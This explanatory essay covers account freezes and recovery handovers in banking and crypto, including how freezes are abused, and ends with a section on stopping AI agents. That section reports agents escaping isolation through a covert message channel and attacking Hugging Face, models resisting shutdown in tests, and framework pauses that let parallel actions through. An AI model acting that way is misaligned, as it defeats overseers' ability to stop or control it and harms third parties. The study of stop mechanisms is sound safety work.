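| Freeze | Who can place it | What still works | What ends it | Wait for a new credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card block in an app | Logged-in cardholder | Refunds, transfers and often subscriptions | One tap | Time for a new card to arrive |
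| Stolen-card report | Cardholder, at any hour | Nothing new on that card | Nothing; the bank sends a new card | Time for the new card to arrive |
| Binance account lock | Logged-in customer | No access until reopening | Customer support, after at least two hours | 24 to 48 hours without withdrawals |
| Binance.US account lock | Logged-in customer | Nothing | Password, login code and photo ID | Review of 48 to 72 hours, then 48 hours without withdrawals |
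| Kraken settings lock | Logged-in customer, in advance | Trading and withdrawals to existing addresses | A wait of 24 hours to 30 days, or the Master Key | No new credentials while the lock is on |
| Singapore bank kill switch | Customer, at any hour | Depends on the bank | Depends on the bank | 12 hours without high-risk activities |
| Gambling block | Cardholder | All other spending | A wait of up to 72 hours in 2020 | Not relevant |
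| Binance Withdraw Protection | Logged-in customer, in advance | Trading | One to seven days, or an early unlock chosen beforehand | Not relevant |

Binance's account lock, Kraken's settings lock, Withdraw Protection and most of the gambling blocks delay the lift. Proof of identity isn't enough when a thief may already have the owner's login, or when the owner herself is acting on impulse or under threat. Binance.US, the Singapore framework and Bitvavo, with its 24-hour hold, put their stated delays on the handover. The card block in an app delays neither step by design, although a replacement card takes time to arrive. The "light switch" gambling blocks had no delay, and for credit freezes the law requires no wait before either step.

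Delaying the lifting of a freeze usually inconveniences customers more than delaying a handover. A customer rarely loses her phone, so she rarely has to wait for a new credential to start working. If lifting a freeze is slow, she has to wait after every false alarm, and she may hesitate to use the freeze when she isn't sure that anything is wrong. Unchained tells its clients to lock their accounts only for urgent security threats, because unlocking requires the video check. Coinbase can tell its customers to lock their accounts before they know whether anything is wrong only if getting back in is fairly easy.

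## How to set the proof and the waiting time

Simple algebra shows roughly how little a mistaken lock must cost for advice like Coinbase's to make sense, how sure a service should be before a handover, and how long it should wait. The three rules derived here are illustrations, not published findings, and the dollar figures are invented.

### When to freeze

Suppose a service thinks there is a chance p that an account is in danger. Let H be the harm that a freeze would avert if the danger is real, and C the cost of a false freeze. If the service does nothing, it can expect a loss of pH. If it freezes the account, it can expect a loss of (1 − p)C, because the freeze does harm only when there was no danger. Freezing is better when pH is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

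p > C / (H + C)

If a theft would do nine times as much harm as a false freeze, the service should freeze the account whenever the chance of theft is above 10%.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient when they aren't sure of the diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer introduced it in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* The benefit of treating a sick patient replaces H, and the harm of treating a healthy one replaces C.

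Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn in *The threshold model revisited* that doctors can count the same risk twice when they define a disease by the outcome that the treatment should prevent. A service could make a similar mistake. If H is the average loss across all break-ins, including those in which the thief took nothing, then p must be the chance of a break-in. If the service used the chance of a theft instead, it would discount for the harmless break-ins twice and freeze too rarely.

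### When to hand over

For a handover, let q be the chance that the claimant is the owner, T the loss from a wrong handover and B the benefit of a right one. On average, a handover gains qB and loses (1 − q)T, so it is worthwhile when:

q > T / (T + B)

B depends on what happens to an owner after the service turns her away. Say a thief could take $20,000. If the owner would never get her money back after a refusal, B is also $20,000, and the service should accept any claim that is more likely true than false. Usually she can come back with more proof, so B is only the value to her of getting in today. If that is $200, the service needs to be about 99% sure that a claim is true before accepting it. A service that gives honest claimants a second chance can therefore be much stricter the first time.

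### How long to wait

A similar calculation gives the best length for a waiting period. Let r be the share of honest claims among those that pass the service's checks, c the harm to an honest claimant from each day of waiting, and k the daily rate at which owners cancel false claims. If k is constant, the share of false claims that remain after d days is e^(−kd). With k = 0.5, about 61% remain after one day and 37% after two.

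The expected loss per claim is then:

(1 − r)T · e^(−kd) + r · c · d

The first part is the loss to thieves, which shrinks as the wait gets longer, and the second is the cost to honest claimants, which grows. The total is lowest when a little more waiting would save exactly as much as it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

d = (1/k) · ln( k(1 − r)T / (rc) )

If this is negative, the best wait is zero.

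For example, take r = 0.98, T = $20,000, c = $30 and k = 0.5. At first, waiting reduces the expected theft by $200 per claim per day (0.5 × 0.02 × $20,000) and costs $29.40 (0.98 × $30). The saving falls as owners cancel false claims, and after about 3.8 days it drops below the cost of waiting. By then, 15% of the false claims remain, and the expected loss per claim, including the cost of waiting, is about $170, compared with $400 with no wait.

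If nobody has objected by then, the chance that the claimant is the owner has risen from 98% to 99.7%. With these figures, the service should stop waiting once that chance reaches 99.7%, whether through a lack of objections or through better proof. If stricter checks cut the share of false claims to less than 0.3%, the service wouldn't need to wait at all.

The result also depends on whose losses and inconvenience the service counts. If it has to refund thefts but counts only a tenth of its customers' inconvenience, the formula gives a wait of more than eight days.

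### Why a slow return makes freezing expensive

Most of the cost of a false freeze comes from the time the owner spends locked out. If she has to wait the same 3.8 days to get back in, a false freeze costs her about $115. With H = $5,000, the service should then freeze her account if the chance of danger is above 2.2%, so a single odd login might be enough.

But if the account belongs to a business that loses $2,000 a day without it, the same wait makes a false freeze cost about $7,670. The service should therefore not freeze the account until the chance of danger is just over 60%, and by then the thief may have finished. The best wait before a handover also falls to zero, because each day of waiting would prevent at most $200 in theft and cost $1,960.

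A service therefore can't decide how readily to freeze without also deciding how long the return will take. But it can make lifting a freeze faster than a handover. If the business can use its usual login to lift a false freeze within an hour, the freeze costs only about $83, so a 1.6% chance of danger is enough to justify it.

| Owner's cost per day | Time to end a false freeze | Cost of a false freeze | Chance of danger that justifies a freeze |
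|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 1 hour | $1.25 | 0.02% |
| $30 | 3.8 days | $115 | 2.2% |
| $2,000 | 1 hour | $83 | 1.6% |
| $2,000 | 3.8 days | $7,670 | 61% |

The time needed to gather proof adds to any official waiting period. Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 77 studies of how people and companies recover cryptographic keys. In one study, 18 people each gave pieces of a secret to five confidants and later had to collect any three. This was practical, but arranging it could take days or weeks. If a service required that kind of proof to lift a freeze, a false freeze could last that long even with no official waiting period.

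American rules on phone numbers limit the harm a freeze can do. A thief who moves a victim's number to his own SIM card receives her login codes, so the FCC (2023), the US telecoms regulator, told carriers to verify customers securely before moving a number and to notify them immediately of any request to move it. According to *New Rules for SIM Change and Number Port Out Requests* (2023), a summary by the law firm HWG, a carrier may also lock an account on its own initiative if it believes the customer is at high risk of fraud. It must then promptly tell her how to remove the lock, comply with any legitimate request to remove it, and let it expire once the high risk is no longer evident. In its notice, the FCC delayed several provisions indefinitely.

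### What NIST requires at each step

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also distinguishes a lift from a handover. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), in the volume numbered SP 800-63B-4, use the word "authenticator" for a credential such as a password or a security key, and ask for different proof at each step:

1. **To report an authenticator lost or stolen**, a customer can log in with a backup, and "only one authentication factor is required to make this report". If she has no backup, the service may instead check the information it collected when it first verified her identity.
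2. **To reactivate a suspended authenticator**, she should log in with a "valid (i.e., not suspended) authenticator" and ask. The service may set a deadline for this.
3. **To recover an account** protected by two factors, she needs two recovery codes obtained by different methods, or one code plus an authenticator that still works. If the service verified her identity when she signed up, she can repeat that check instead.

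NIST adds that recovery "may involve extended waiting times" but doesn't say how long they should be. Reactivation requires only a login and a request, so a customer who finds her lost security key could have it working again in minutes. A thief can't use the stolen key to lift its own suspension. If he also knows her password, he might be able to use it to reactivate the key, so she would be wise to change the password as well.

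NIST also says that failing to cancel a compromised authenticator usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. In the freezing rule, this means H is usually larger than C, so a service should be willing to act on less than even odds. The business that loses $2,000 a day is an exception if it takes 3.8 days to get its account back, because a false freeze would then cost it more than the $5,000 a justified one would save.

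### Owners who don't respond

The least certain number in the waiting formula is k, the rate at which owners cancel false claims. Only three of the 77 studies that Becerra Sanchez and colleagues reviewed tested recovery with users, and none of the three included people dealing with a theft. Some cryptocurrency wallets already rely on owners to respond in time. Safe, for example, lets a designated helper propose a new owner, and the current signers can cancel the change during a delay.

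An experiment on login alerts gives some idea of how owners might respond. Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, had people create an account for what looked like a study of mental rotation. A week later, 119 of them received an email about a login they hadn't made. Only 26 (22%) changed their password within the 48 hours they had to react. With k = 0.5, 63% would have reacted in that time.

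About 80% of all participants who got an alert email in the study remembered it, and about two-thirds read it immediately. But among those who should have changed their password and didn't, 14 thought the email looked suspicious and eight didn't understand it.

If owners react at a constant rate and 22% do so within two days, k is about 0.12 and the best wait in the example rises slightly, to 4.2 days. But a constant rate implies that nearly everyone reacts eventually, which seems unlikely given how quickly most people read the email and moved on. If instead only 22% of owners ever react, most of them on the first day, the best wait is a little under one day and about four in five false claims succeed. The experiment ended after 48 hours, so its results fit either assumption.

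The share of people who act is probably higher than 22% for a bank account. The account in the study was worth little to the participants, and Markert and colleagues expect more people to act when they value the account. An email saying that someone else will get control on Friday unless the owner cancels is also harder to ignore than one reporting a login.

Clearer notices may help more than longer waits. Only 9% of the 72 real login alerts the researchers collected had a button for reporting whether the login was legitimate. If one-tap cancellation raised k from 0.5 to 2, the best wait in the example would fall from 3.8 days to less than two, and fewer than 4% of false claims would go uncancelled during that time.

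### Thieves who choose their moment

The formula also assumes that thieves file claims at random times. *Phoenix* (Kirstein, Grossman and colleagues, 2021), a design for a cryptocurrency vault with delayed withdrawals, notes that a basic vault of this kind is safe as long as the owner checks it at least once per delay period. If an owner checks her account every Sunday morning and a thief files a claim that afternoon, a 3.8-day wait will end before she looks again. A seven-day wait would let her stop him, unless she was on holiday and missed the next check.

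Some cryptocurrency researchers have proposed much longer waits for this reason. In *Reactive Key-Loss Protection in Blockchains*, Blackshear, Chalkias and colleagues propose letting anyone claim an account without proof, and letting the owner cancel the claim by signing with her key. They suggest a wait of months or even years, because she may be travelling, her key may be in a safe, or an attacker may stop her objection from reaching the blockchain. They leave the exact length to future research. *Protecting Quantum Procrastinators with Signature Lifting* (2023) proposes a full year for certain claims on coins, partly so that owners have time to notice an attempted theft. This long wait is easier to accept because owners who can spend their coins another way can avoid it.

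The waiting formula would give less than 12 days even if half of all claims were false. With k = 0.5, it implies that the chance of an owner still not having noticed after a month is about one in three million. That is far too low, because real people go on long trips and spend weeks in hospital. To protect them, a service has to consider how long its customers are sometimes away as well as how quickly they usually respond.

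A thief who controls the owner's email account can delete the notice, as with Kraken's settings lock. NIST requires services to let customers register at least two notification addresses, and to send recovery notices to all of them except postal addresses. If the only non-postal address is the one that received a recovery code, the service must also send a letter.

If the owner has died or is unconscious, k is zero, and a waiting period only delays the thief briefly. Blessing, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of web authentication, call a delay essential when friends or relatives can help someone recover an account, but warn that it doesn't protect an owner who has died. A relative who is her recovery contact could pose as her and wait. They are even more sceptical of proposals to give access to anyone who knows the account name if nobody objects in time. When the owner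 can't object, the service needs proof instead of relying on the lack of an objection. Apple, for example, has a separate procedure for a contact chosen in advance, who has to present a death certificate.

Thieves can also try again. In the worked example, each false claim has a 15% chance of surviving the wait. If a thief files five claims one after another and the service treats each as if it were the first, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55%. Blackshear and colleagues would discourage this by making each claimant pay a fee, which the owner keeps if she cancels the claim.

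Kirstein and colleagues worried about the same kind of attrition, since an owner who has to cancel one withdrawal after another could lose everything by missing one. Their vault lets her use a key from secure storage to block all withdrawals until a date she chooses. Anyone with such a key can postpone that date, but nobody can bring it forward. She no longer has to keep watch, but if the thief also has one of these keys, he can keep postponing the date so that she can't withdraw her money either.

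## How freezes are turned against account holders

A thief who keeps postponing the date a vault opens never gets the coins inside, but he may get the owner to pay him to stop. A stalker or business rival may just want the owner locked out, and the police may want to hold stolen money that has passed through the account. The harm they can do depends partly on what they must provide to get the account frozen, which can be as little as a phone number.

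### Lockouts that need no password

Many services lock an account after a few wrong passwords to stop repeated guessing. But a wrong guess only shows that someone doesn't know the password. If five wrong guesses lock an account for 15 minutes, anyone who knows the username can keep the owner out all day with 480 guesses, which a simple script can send.

The bank software for GNU Taler, a free-software payment system, is designed to prevent this kind of lockout. *LibEufin Bank Account Lockout & Recovery* (2024) explains that usernames are public, so knowing one must not be enough to block an account. The software therefore never locks an account over wrong passwords. It relies on strong passwords and leaves it to the bank's operator to limit how fast anyone can try them. If that limit applies per username, however, an attack would also slow down the owner's attempts to log in.

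After entering the correct password, the customer must enter a code sent by text message or email. Too many wrong codes do lock the account, since only someone with the password can get that far. The bank counts wrong codes across the whole account, because an attacker could otherwise get more guesses by requesting a new code.

WhatsApp has twice had trouble with freezes that required only a phone number. The Next Web (2021) described an attack that the security researchers Luis Márquez Carpintero and Ernesto Canales Pereña had discovered:

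1. The attacker installs WhatsApp, enters the victim's number and keeps requesting login codes until WhatsApp stops sending them for 12 hours.
2. He sets up a new email address and tells WhatsApp's support team that the phone is lost or stolen.
3. The support team deactivates the account without properly checking whether the email address belongs to its owner.

The attack took about 36 hours. WhatsApp's two measures each make sense alone, since the pause stops people from guessing codes and deactivation protects someone whose phone is gone. But together they could keep the owner out, because she needed a new code to log back in and WhatsApp had stopped sending codes.

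In July 2023, Jake Moore, a former head of digital forensics in law enforcement, found a much simpler method. According to The CyberWire's *WhatsApp accounts potentially at risk*, anyone could email WhatsApp from any address with a phone number and a short sentence asking it to deactivate a lost or stolen account. Verdict explained that the process was easy because people who lose a phone need to disable their account quickly.

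The owner could undo the freeze by logging in again, so a single false freeze might take her only a few minutes to fix. But Moore pointed out that a script could keep sending the email. WhatsApp also deleted accounts that nobody reactivated within 30 days, as gHacks' *You may deactivate anyone's WhatsApp account with a simple email* noted, so an owner who was in hospital or on a long trip could lose her account permanently. Until then, her contacts could still see and message the account, so they might not realize that she wasn't reading their messages.

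WhatsApp appears to have suspended automatic deactivation first. *Critical WhatsApp Account Vulnerability Addressed* (Ikeda, 2023) reports that it then began to require documentation with each request. This should stop most strangers, but it also slows down owners, who may have lost their phone and papers in the same stolen bag. WhatsApp could instead have kept accepting unverified requests but ignored repeats for, say, a month after the owner logged back in. The owner would then have needed documents only if she lost her phone during that month.

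### When a thief asks for the freeze

Holding a certificate's private key is enough to justify a request to revoke the certificate, because revocation stops others from trusting the key that signed the request. This reasoning fails if the freeze blocks something else and leaves the stolen credential working.

For example, many people can lock a lost phone through an online account. A thief who learns the account's password can lock the phone while its owner is using it and display a message demanding $100. The phone was in no danger, and locking it does not stop the thief from using the password, which he can use to unlock the phone once she pays. The freeze therefore lets him charge the owner for access to her own phone.

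How much he can charge depends on how long the lock would otherwise last. The business in the earlier example loses $2,000 a day, so it might pay up to about $7,670 to avoid a 3.8-day lockout, but no more than $83 if it could get back in within an hour without his help.

A service can make this kind of blackmail much harder by disabling the credential used to request the freeze and requiring something else to lift it. At Binance.US, a thief with a customer's password and login codes can lock her account, but he also needs her photo ID to unlock it. She might still pay him if she believed he could let her back in, so it would help if the lock screen included instructions for unlocking the account herself.

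Taler's bank stops accepting a password once someone who has it enters too many wrong codes. Devices that are already logged in keep working, and the owner can use one to set a new password and unlock the account. If she isn't logged in anywhere, she has to ask an administrator to set a new password. The exception for logged-in devices could also help a thief who has taken one of them.

### Indian accounts frozen over a stranger's complaint

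In the cases above, the person who wanted the freeze meant harm, but in India, genuine fraud victims have also set off freezes on the accounts of people they have never dealt with. When someone reports an online fraud, a national system run under the Ministry of Home Affairs traces the money from account to account, and banks hold any of it they find.

*Problem With CFCFRMS* (Kushwaha, 2026), a practising lawyer's critique of this system, describes an architecture firm in Kochi that lost access to more than 1.35 million rupees. Its bank told it only that police in Mumbai had ordered the hold after a complaint by a man from Gujarat. The police didn't answer calls or emails. The two payments that led to the hold eventually turned out to be nine and ten steps away from the fraud. One was an advance from a genuine client, and the other had come from the firm's own account.

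According to Kushwaha, before 2026 a disputed sum of 10 rupees (about ten US cents) routinely led to a freeze on an entire account. Official guidance allowed a bank to hold the disputed sum based on a complaint's acknowledgement number, but some banks froze the whole account without a police request. A rival could therefore have got a shop's account frozen by paying the shop 10 rupees and reporting the payment as fraud.

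The total number of false freezes is unclear. News On AIR's *Govt Saves Over ₹8,600 Crore in Cyber Fraud Cases* (2026) reports that the government said it had saved more than 86 billion rupees across 2.4 million complaints. That averages about 36,000 rupees per complaint, so the system clearly helps victims. The government had also shared details of more than 2.7 million suspected *mule accounts*, which criminals use to pass on stolen money, but it didn't say how many of them banks froze or how many belonged to innocent people.

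One of the best-documented cases is the Delhi High Court's *Malabar Gold and Diamond Limited & Ors. versus Union of India* (2026). The jeweller had sold about 142 million rupees' worth of gold to a company that was later accused of fraud. Between late February and late March 2025, banks put holds on about 8 million rupees of the jeweller's money, although nobody had filed a complaint against it. In November and December 2025, the court told the authorities to say whether the jeweller was involved in the fraud, but by January they had produced nothing. The court found no justification for freezing the jeweller's money indefinitely without giving reasons.

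Although the holds covered less than 6% of what the customer had spent, the court accepted that they disrupted salaries and daily expenses. Freezing only the disputed money is much better than freezing the whole account, but it can still do a lot of harm if it lasts ten months.

### Who may order a freeze, and for how long

India's code of criminal procedure already provides for a quick freeze and a slow handover. Under section 107, a magistrate can freeze suspected proceeds of crime without first telling the holder, if a warning would defeat the purpose. Otherwise, the magistrate can give the holder 14 days to object. The money goes to victims only after the magistrate finds that it came from a crime.

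The Delhi court held that the police must use this procedure to freeze an account, because section 106, which they often rely on, only lets them seize property as evidence. Mahajani's *Nagpur Bench Of Bombay HC* (2025) reports that the Bombay High Court had ruled the same way in November 2025, although it allowed holds on the disputed sum. The Allahabad High Court, however, let the police use section 106, but only for money they suspect is connected to a crime, according to Verdictum's *Police Cannot Freeze Entire Bank Account Without Linking Whole Balance* (2026). The courts disagree about who can order a freeze, but they agree that a small suspicious payment doesn't justify freezing everything else.

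On 2 January 2026, the Ministry of Home Affairs issued a new procedure that makes holding the disputed sum the norm. Account holders can now complain to a designated district police officer, and the complaint is escalated automatically if nobody responds within 15 days. For frauds below 50,000 rupees, banks must lift a freeze after 90 days unless a court has ordered it to continue.

Kushwaha welcomes these changes but points out several gaps. The procedure isn't a law, so a bank that receives an old-style order from another state may follow it. Nobody has to tell the customer about the hold, and she often finds out when a payment fails. Someone whose account is in one state while the complaint is in another may have to deal with the police and courts of both. Holds above 50,000 rupees have no deadline, so they can last for years while an investigation stays open. Kushwaha proposes written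 notice within 48 hours, a national office for disputes between states, and a rule that police must get a judge's approval to keep any hold beyond 90 days.

Courts have had to intervene repeatedly. In August 2026, the Supreme Court told the states to put the new complaints system into operation and said that people who use it can still go to court (The Pioneer, 2026, *SC gives RBI four weeks to frame SOP on cyber fraud accounts*). The same month, the Allahabad High Court directed banks to follow the ministry's procedure (Upadhyay, 2026, *Allahabad High Court Directs Banks To Follow MHA SOP For Frozen Accounts*). The Rajasthan High Court issued its own guidelines against "indiscriminate" freezing (Prasad, 2026, *Rajasthan High Court Issues Guidelines To Combat Blanket Freezing Of Bank Accounts*), under which holders should normally be able to use the rest of their balance (Bar and Bench, *Rajasthan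 High Court lays down rules to prevent indiscriminate freezing*).

Some account holders are harmed first by criminals who misuse their personal details and then by the freeze that follows. In November 2026, the Allahabad High Court asked the central government to help such people when their accounts stay frozen indefinitely (Upadhyay, 2026, *Allahabad High Court Asks Centre To Find Solution To Indefinite Freezing*).

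Part of the problem may be that the people who place these freezes lose nothing when a freeze is false. Under the freezing rule, a bank in that position should freeze an account on any suspicion at all. The Supreme Court has since asked the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, to consider strengthening its proposed rules on banks' liability for cyber fraud. Stronger rules would encourage banks to catch more fraud, but unless banks also had to compensate people for false freezes, they could freeze even more innocent accounts.

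Faster refunds can also harm innocent account holders. *Digital arrest scams* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the Supreme Court gave banks 48 hours to return frozen money to fraud victims once a competent authority orders it. Victims had often waited weeks or months. But paying out frozen money is a handover, and an innocent holder may never get it back. The 48-hour deadline is reasonable if the authority has already heard from the holder, but otherwise a mistaken freeze could become a permanent loss within two days.

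### Thailand's wide net

Thailand had a similar problem in September 2025, but responded more quickly. Police and banks had been freezing every account that suspicious money had passed through. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) quotes a central bank official as saying that victims take about 20 hours on average to realize they have been defrauded and report it. By then, the thieves have moved the money through many accounts and spent some of it, which is why the authorities froze so many.

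Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact* reports that an average of 10,000 accounts were flagged per week that month. Some customers had negative balances, according to MLex's *Thailand's central bank freezes accounts in fraud crackdown* (2025).

Fear of a freeze also affected people whose accounts still worked. Some shopkeepers stopped accepting transfers because any customer's payment might turn out to be stolen money. A pork satay vendor in Nakhon Ratchasima put up a notice refusing them. The central bank later blamed worries about freezes for unusually large cash withdrawals in September 2025, according to Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026). In a survey by Suan Dusit Poll (2025), 38% of respondents were highly concerned that a bank might freeze their account without their knowledge, though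 62% still trusted banks and government agencies to protect innocent people. A service will therefore underestimate the harm from false freezes if it counts only the losses of people whose accounts it wrongly froze.

The authorities changed the rules within weeks. The Nation Thailand's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reports that banks would release innocent people's money within four hours to one working day, instead of three to seven days. They would suspend only the sum linked to the fraud and notify the customer by text message or in the banking app. They were also developing a system to find and release innocent people's accounts without waiting for a complaint.

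Releasing accounts faster leaves fewer innocent customers locked out. If banks wrongly froze 10,000 accounts a week and took five days to release each one, about 7,100 innocent customers would be locked out at any given time. If release took one day, there would be about 1,400, and if it took four hours, about 240. The true numbers are lower, because some of the flagged accounts belonged to criminals.

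False freezes still happen in Thailand. According to Thairath Online, officials preparing new measures for 2026 acknowledged that the measures might affect innocent people, and told anyone whose account was wrongly suspended to call a hotline and verify their identity. The new rules were also due, from August 2026, to let victims request refunds without a court order, which makes it even more important that innocent account holders can object before the money leaves.

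### What the remedies cost

The most obvious remedy is to require a little more proof before a freeze, as CoinJar does with its security questions. But any check will also turn away some people in real danger. If a theft does nine times as much harm as a false freeze, a check is worthwhile only if it stops more than nine false freezes for every genuine freeze it blocks. WhatsApp's documentation rule might easily meet that standard if scripts are sending thousands of malicious requests, but fail to meet it if nearly all requests come from people who have lost their phones.

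A check also doesn't prevent a freeze that someone requests honestly but wrongly. The complaint that led to the jeweller's frozen money may well have been true. An expiry date helps more in such cases, because whoever wants to keep the freeze has to come back with better evidence, and a busy police officer can't leave an account frozen by doing nothing. The Kerala High Court, for instance, has required police to tell the bank if they need a freeze to last more than eight months. The drawback is that a guilty holder may get the money back because the police were slow. Letting a judge extend the freeze reduces this risk, but only if the police apply in time.

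Freezing only the disputed sum has a drawback too. If a fraud victim has reported one payment but the thief took five, the thief can still use the other four. A bank could freeze the whole account for a few hours while it looks for related payments, then release everything except the suspicious sums.

Penalties deter only people whom the service can identify. Someone who sends WhatsApp an anonymous email risks very little, whereas someone who files a false police complaint in her own name could face consequences. A deposit that the requester loses after a false freeze, like the claim fee that Blackshear and colleagues proposed, can deter even people the service can't identify. But it would also discourage a real victim who has just lost access to her money. Neither remedy would have prevented most of the harm in Thailand, where the authorities decided how widely to freeze accounts.

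The best remedy for most false freezes is probably to lift them quickly once the holder shows that she is the person who used the account before. Taler accepts a device that is already logged in as sufficient proof, which is sensible when the threat is a stranger with a stolen password. Such proof wouldn't help in a fraud inquiry, because a criminal can also prove that the account is his. In that case, the holder needs to explain where the money came from, for instance with an invoice, and someone at the bank or the police has to read the explanation promptly.

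### A recovery that anyone can start

Bitcoin developers have had to decide how much proof to require when no bank or court can correct a mistake. *OP_VAULT* (O'Beirne and Sanders, 2023), a proposal also known as BIP 345, describes a vault from which the owner can withdraw coins only after a delay, such as one day. If a thief steals her everyday key and starts a withdrawal, she has until the delay ends to send the coins to a recovery address she chose in advance. She can make the key to that address very hard to use, for example by keeping it only on paper or splitting it among devices from different manufacturers. The proposal is now closed, and its suggested replacement is BIP 443.

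Starting a recovery works much like a freeze. A stranger who starts one gains nothing, because the coins can only go to the owner's backup address, but the owner then has the trouble of using her backup key. She chooses between two ways of controlling who can start a recovery.

"Unauthorized" recovery requires no key. The vault contains only a fingerprint of the recovery address, and anyone who can produce the address can send the coins there, so losing a key doesn't stop the owner from starting a recovery. But the first recovery makes the address public, and anyone who sees it can then trigger recovery of any of her other vaults he can find that use the same address. O'Beirne and Sanders therefore tell owners to expect to recover all vaults that share an address at once, and recommend separate recovery addresses for vaults with different everyday keys.

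"Authorized" recovery requires an extra key. If the owner loses it, she can't start a recovery when a thief appears. If an attacker steals it, he can start a recovery with such a low fee that it takes a long time, but she can replace his transaction with one that pays more. O'Beirne and Sanders recommend this version, partly because it makes fees easier to manage and lets owners recover different vaults together. They suggest a simple key that the owner writes down, copies and keeps offline.

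They recommend copies because losing this key is much worse than leaking it. Suppose a vault holds $50,000, and the owner has a 1% chance each year of needing to recover it and a 5% chance of having lost the key when she does. Her expected loss is $25 a year. If extra copies cut the chance of losing the key to 1%, they save her $20 a year. Suppose they also add a 2% chance each year that someone will find a copy and start a false recovery. If that costs her $300 in fees and trouble, the added expected loss is only $6 a year.

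A recovery can also be expensive when the danger is real. *OP_VAULT comments*, a review of the proposal on the Delving Bitcoin forum, describes a thief who withdraws a small amount and puts the rest back in the vault. The owner may have to pay a high fee to get her recovery through in time, possibly more than the thief was taking. Paying is probably still wise, because he has her everyday key and can try again with a larger amount.

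### When an open trigger is tolerable

A service can let almost anyone trigger a freeze if a false one is short, affects little, can be traced to whoever requested it, and isn't worth paying to end. If the owner can lift the freeze within an hour, they have little reason to pay a blackmailer, and if the service knows who requested it, it can ignore that person next time. The service still needs to limit repeated freezes, since 24 one-hour freezes in a row would lock the owner out for a day.

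Suppose a bank lets anyone freeze a customer's outgoing transfers for one hour by phone, at most once a week, and records who called. For a customer who loses $30 per day of lockout, a false freeze every week would cost only $65 a year. Letting anyone call is worthwhile for her if it has more than about a 1.3% chance each year of preventing a $5,000 theft. A business that loses $2,000 per day of lockout could lose more than $4,300 a year to weekly false freezes, so it should be able to require a password from anyone who wants to freeze its account.

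## How to make a stop take effect on an AI agent

A bank can freeze a customer's transfers from one place, because every transfer goes through the bank's own systems. An AI agent often has no single place from which it can be stopped. Its parts may run on several companies' computers, and some can keep running after others have stopped.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the parts of an AI agent. A language model only produces text. A program around it, the *harness*, sends the model a request, carries out the actions in its reply, returns the results, and repeats this until the task is done. The harness acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and some of these run for minutes at a time. It may also start helper agents, and a schedule can start new work when nobody is watching.

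Suppose a small company uses an agent to pay its invoices. The owner sees a payment to a supplier she doesn't recognize and presses Stop. The model may stop writing immediately, but the program running it may have just sent the bank another payment, a helper agent may be working through last month's invoices, and a scheduled task may start the agent again at 6 a.m. The agent's login at the bank also still works. The emergency stop has to deal with all of these.

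Making a stop take effect is difficult even for someone who wrote the whole program. Joshi built a harness and checked it against 30 requirements, including "A stop that is true everywhere". In tests that used scripted replies instead of a real model, the harness started no new tools and sent no new model requests after a stop. But it still failed the requirement because it didn't meet at least one of the other parts.

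### Six places to stop an agent

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how societies stop dangerous machines, identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent. Different companies usually control these places, and a stop at any one leaves something running or unfinished.

| Where to stop it | Who usually controls this | What the stop leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions that the model has already issued |
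| Connections to tools and services | Company deploying the agent | The program, which may retry or use another tool |
| The server running the program | Deploying company or its cloud provider | The model, and the chance to start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program, with tool calls already under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only their acquisition |
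| The power supply | Utility or data center | Anything running elsewhere, and possibly damaged logs |

The owner of the small company can cut the program's connections or shut down its server. If she blocks only the bank's website, the program may try to pay through another service, so she needs to cut all its connections at once. If she shuts down the server, she should also turn off any feature that automatically restarts crashed programs.

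None of these stops can undo what the agent has already done, such as sending messages or making payments. Any records it changed stay changed until someone corrects them.

During a security test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software components, which they were meant to read but not change. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perez notes that closing the agents' message channel would have been another way to interrupt them, and that no AI law or standard in the study covers this. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A service can therefore block an agent's actions without access to the agent, but this protects only that service.

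Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. When a stop was possible but didn't happen, the missing element was usually legal authority, or the technical means if the system was agentic. Two-thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical harm, so this finding may apply more to vehicles and robots than to software that pays invoices.

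Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so a stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation. It can instead act on the program that runs the model, because the model's text has no effect until that program carries it out. As Perez points out, the program is conventional software, and someone can revoke its credentials or cut its connections regardless of what the model writes.

### When a pause lets other actions through

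Conventional software can also fail to stop. Developers often build agents with a framework, a ready-made kit with controls that pause an agent until a person approves an action, cancel its work, or end it after a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these controls in six widely used open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

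The first tests used no AI model, so any failure had to come from the framework. For each control, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could test it and decided in advance what would count as a failure. Each action only added a line to a log, which showed when the action happened. In the test of the approval pause, one branch requested approval while a parallel branch carried out an action. The pause had failed if the action appeared in the log before anyone had answered the request.

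All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action failed to stop the whole agent. Each paused only the branch that had asked and let the parallel branch carry on, so a person who then clicked "reject" was too late to stop that branch. CrewAI was not among the five because it asks for feedback only after an action.

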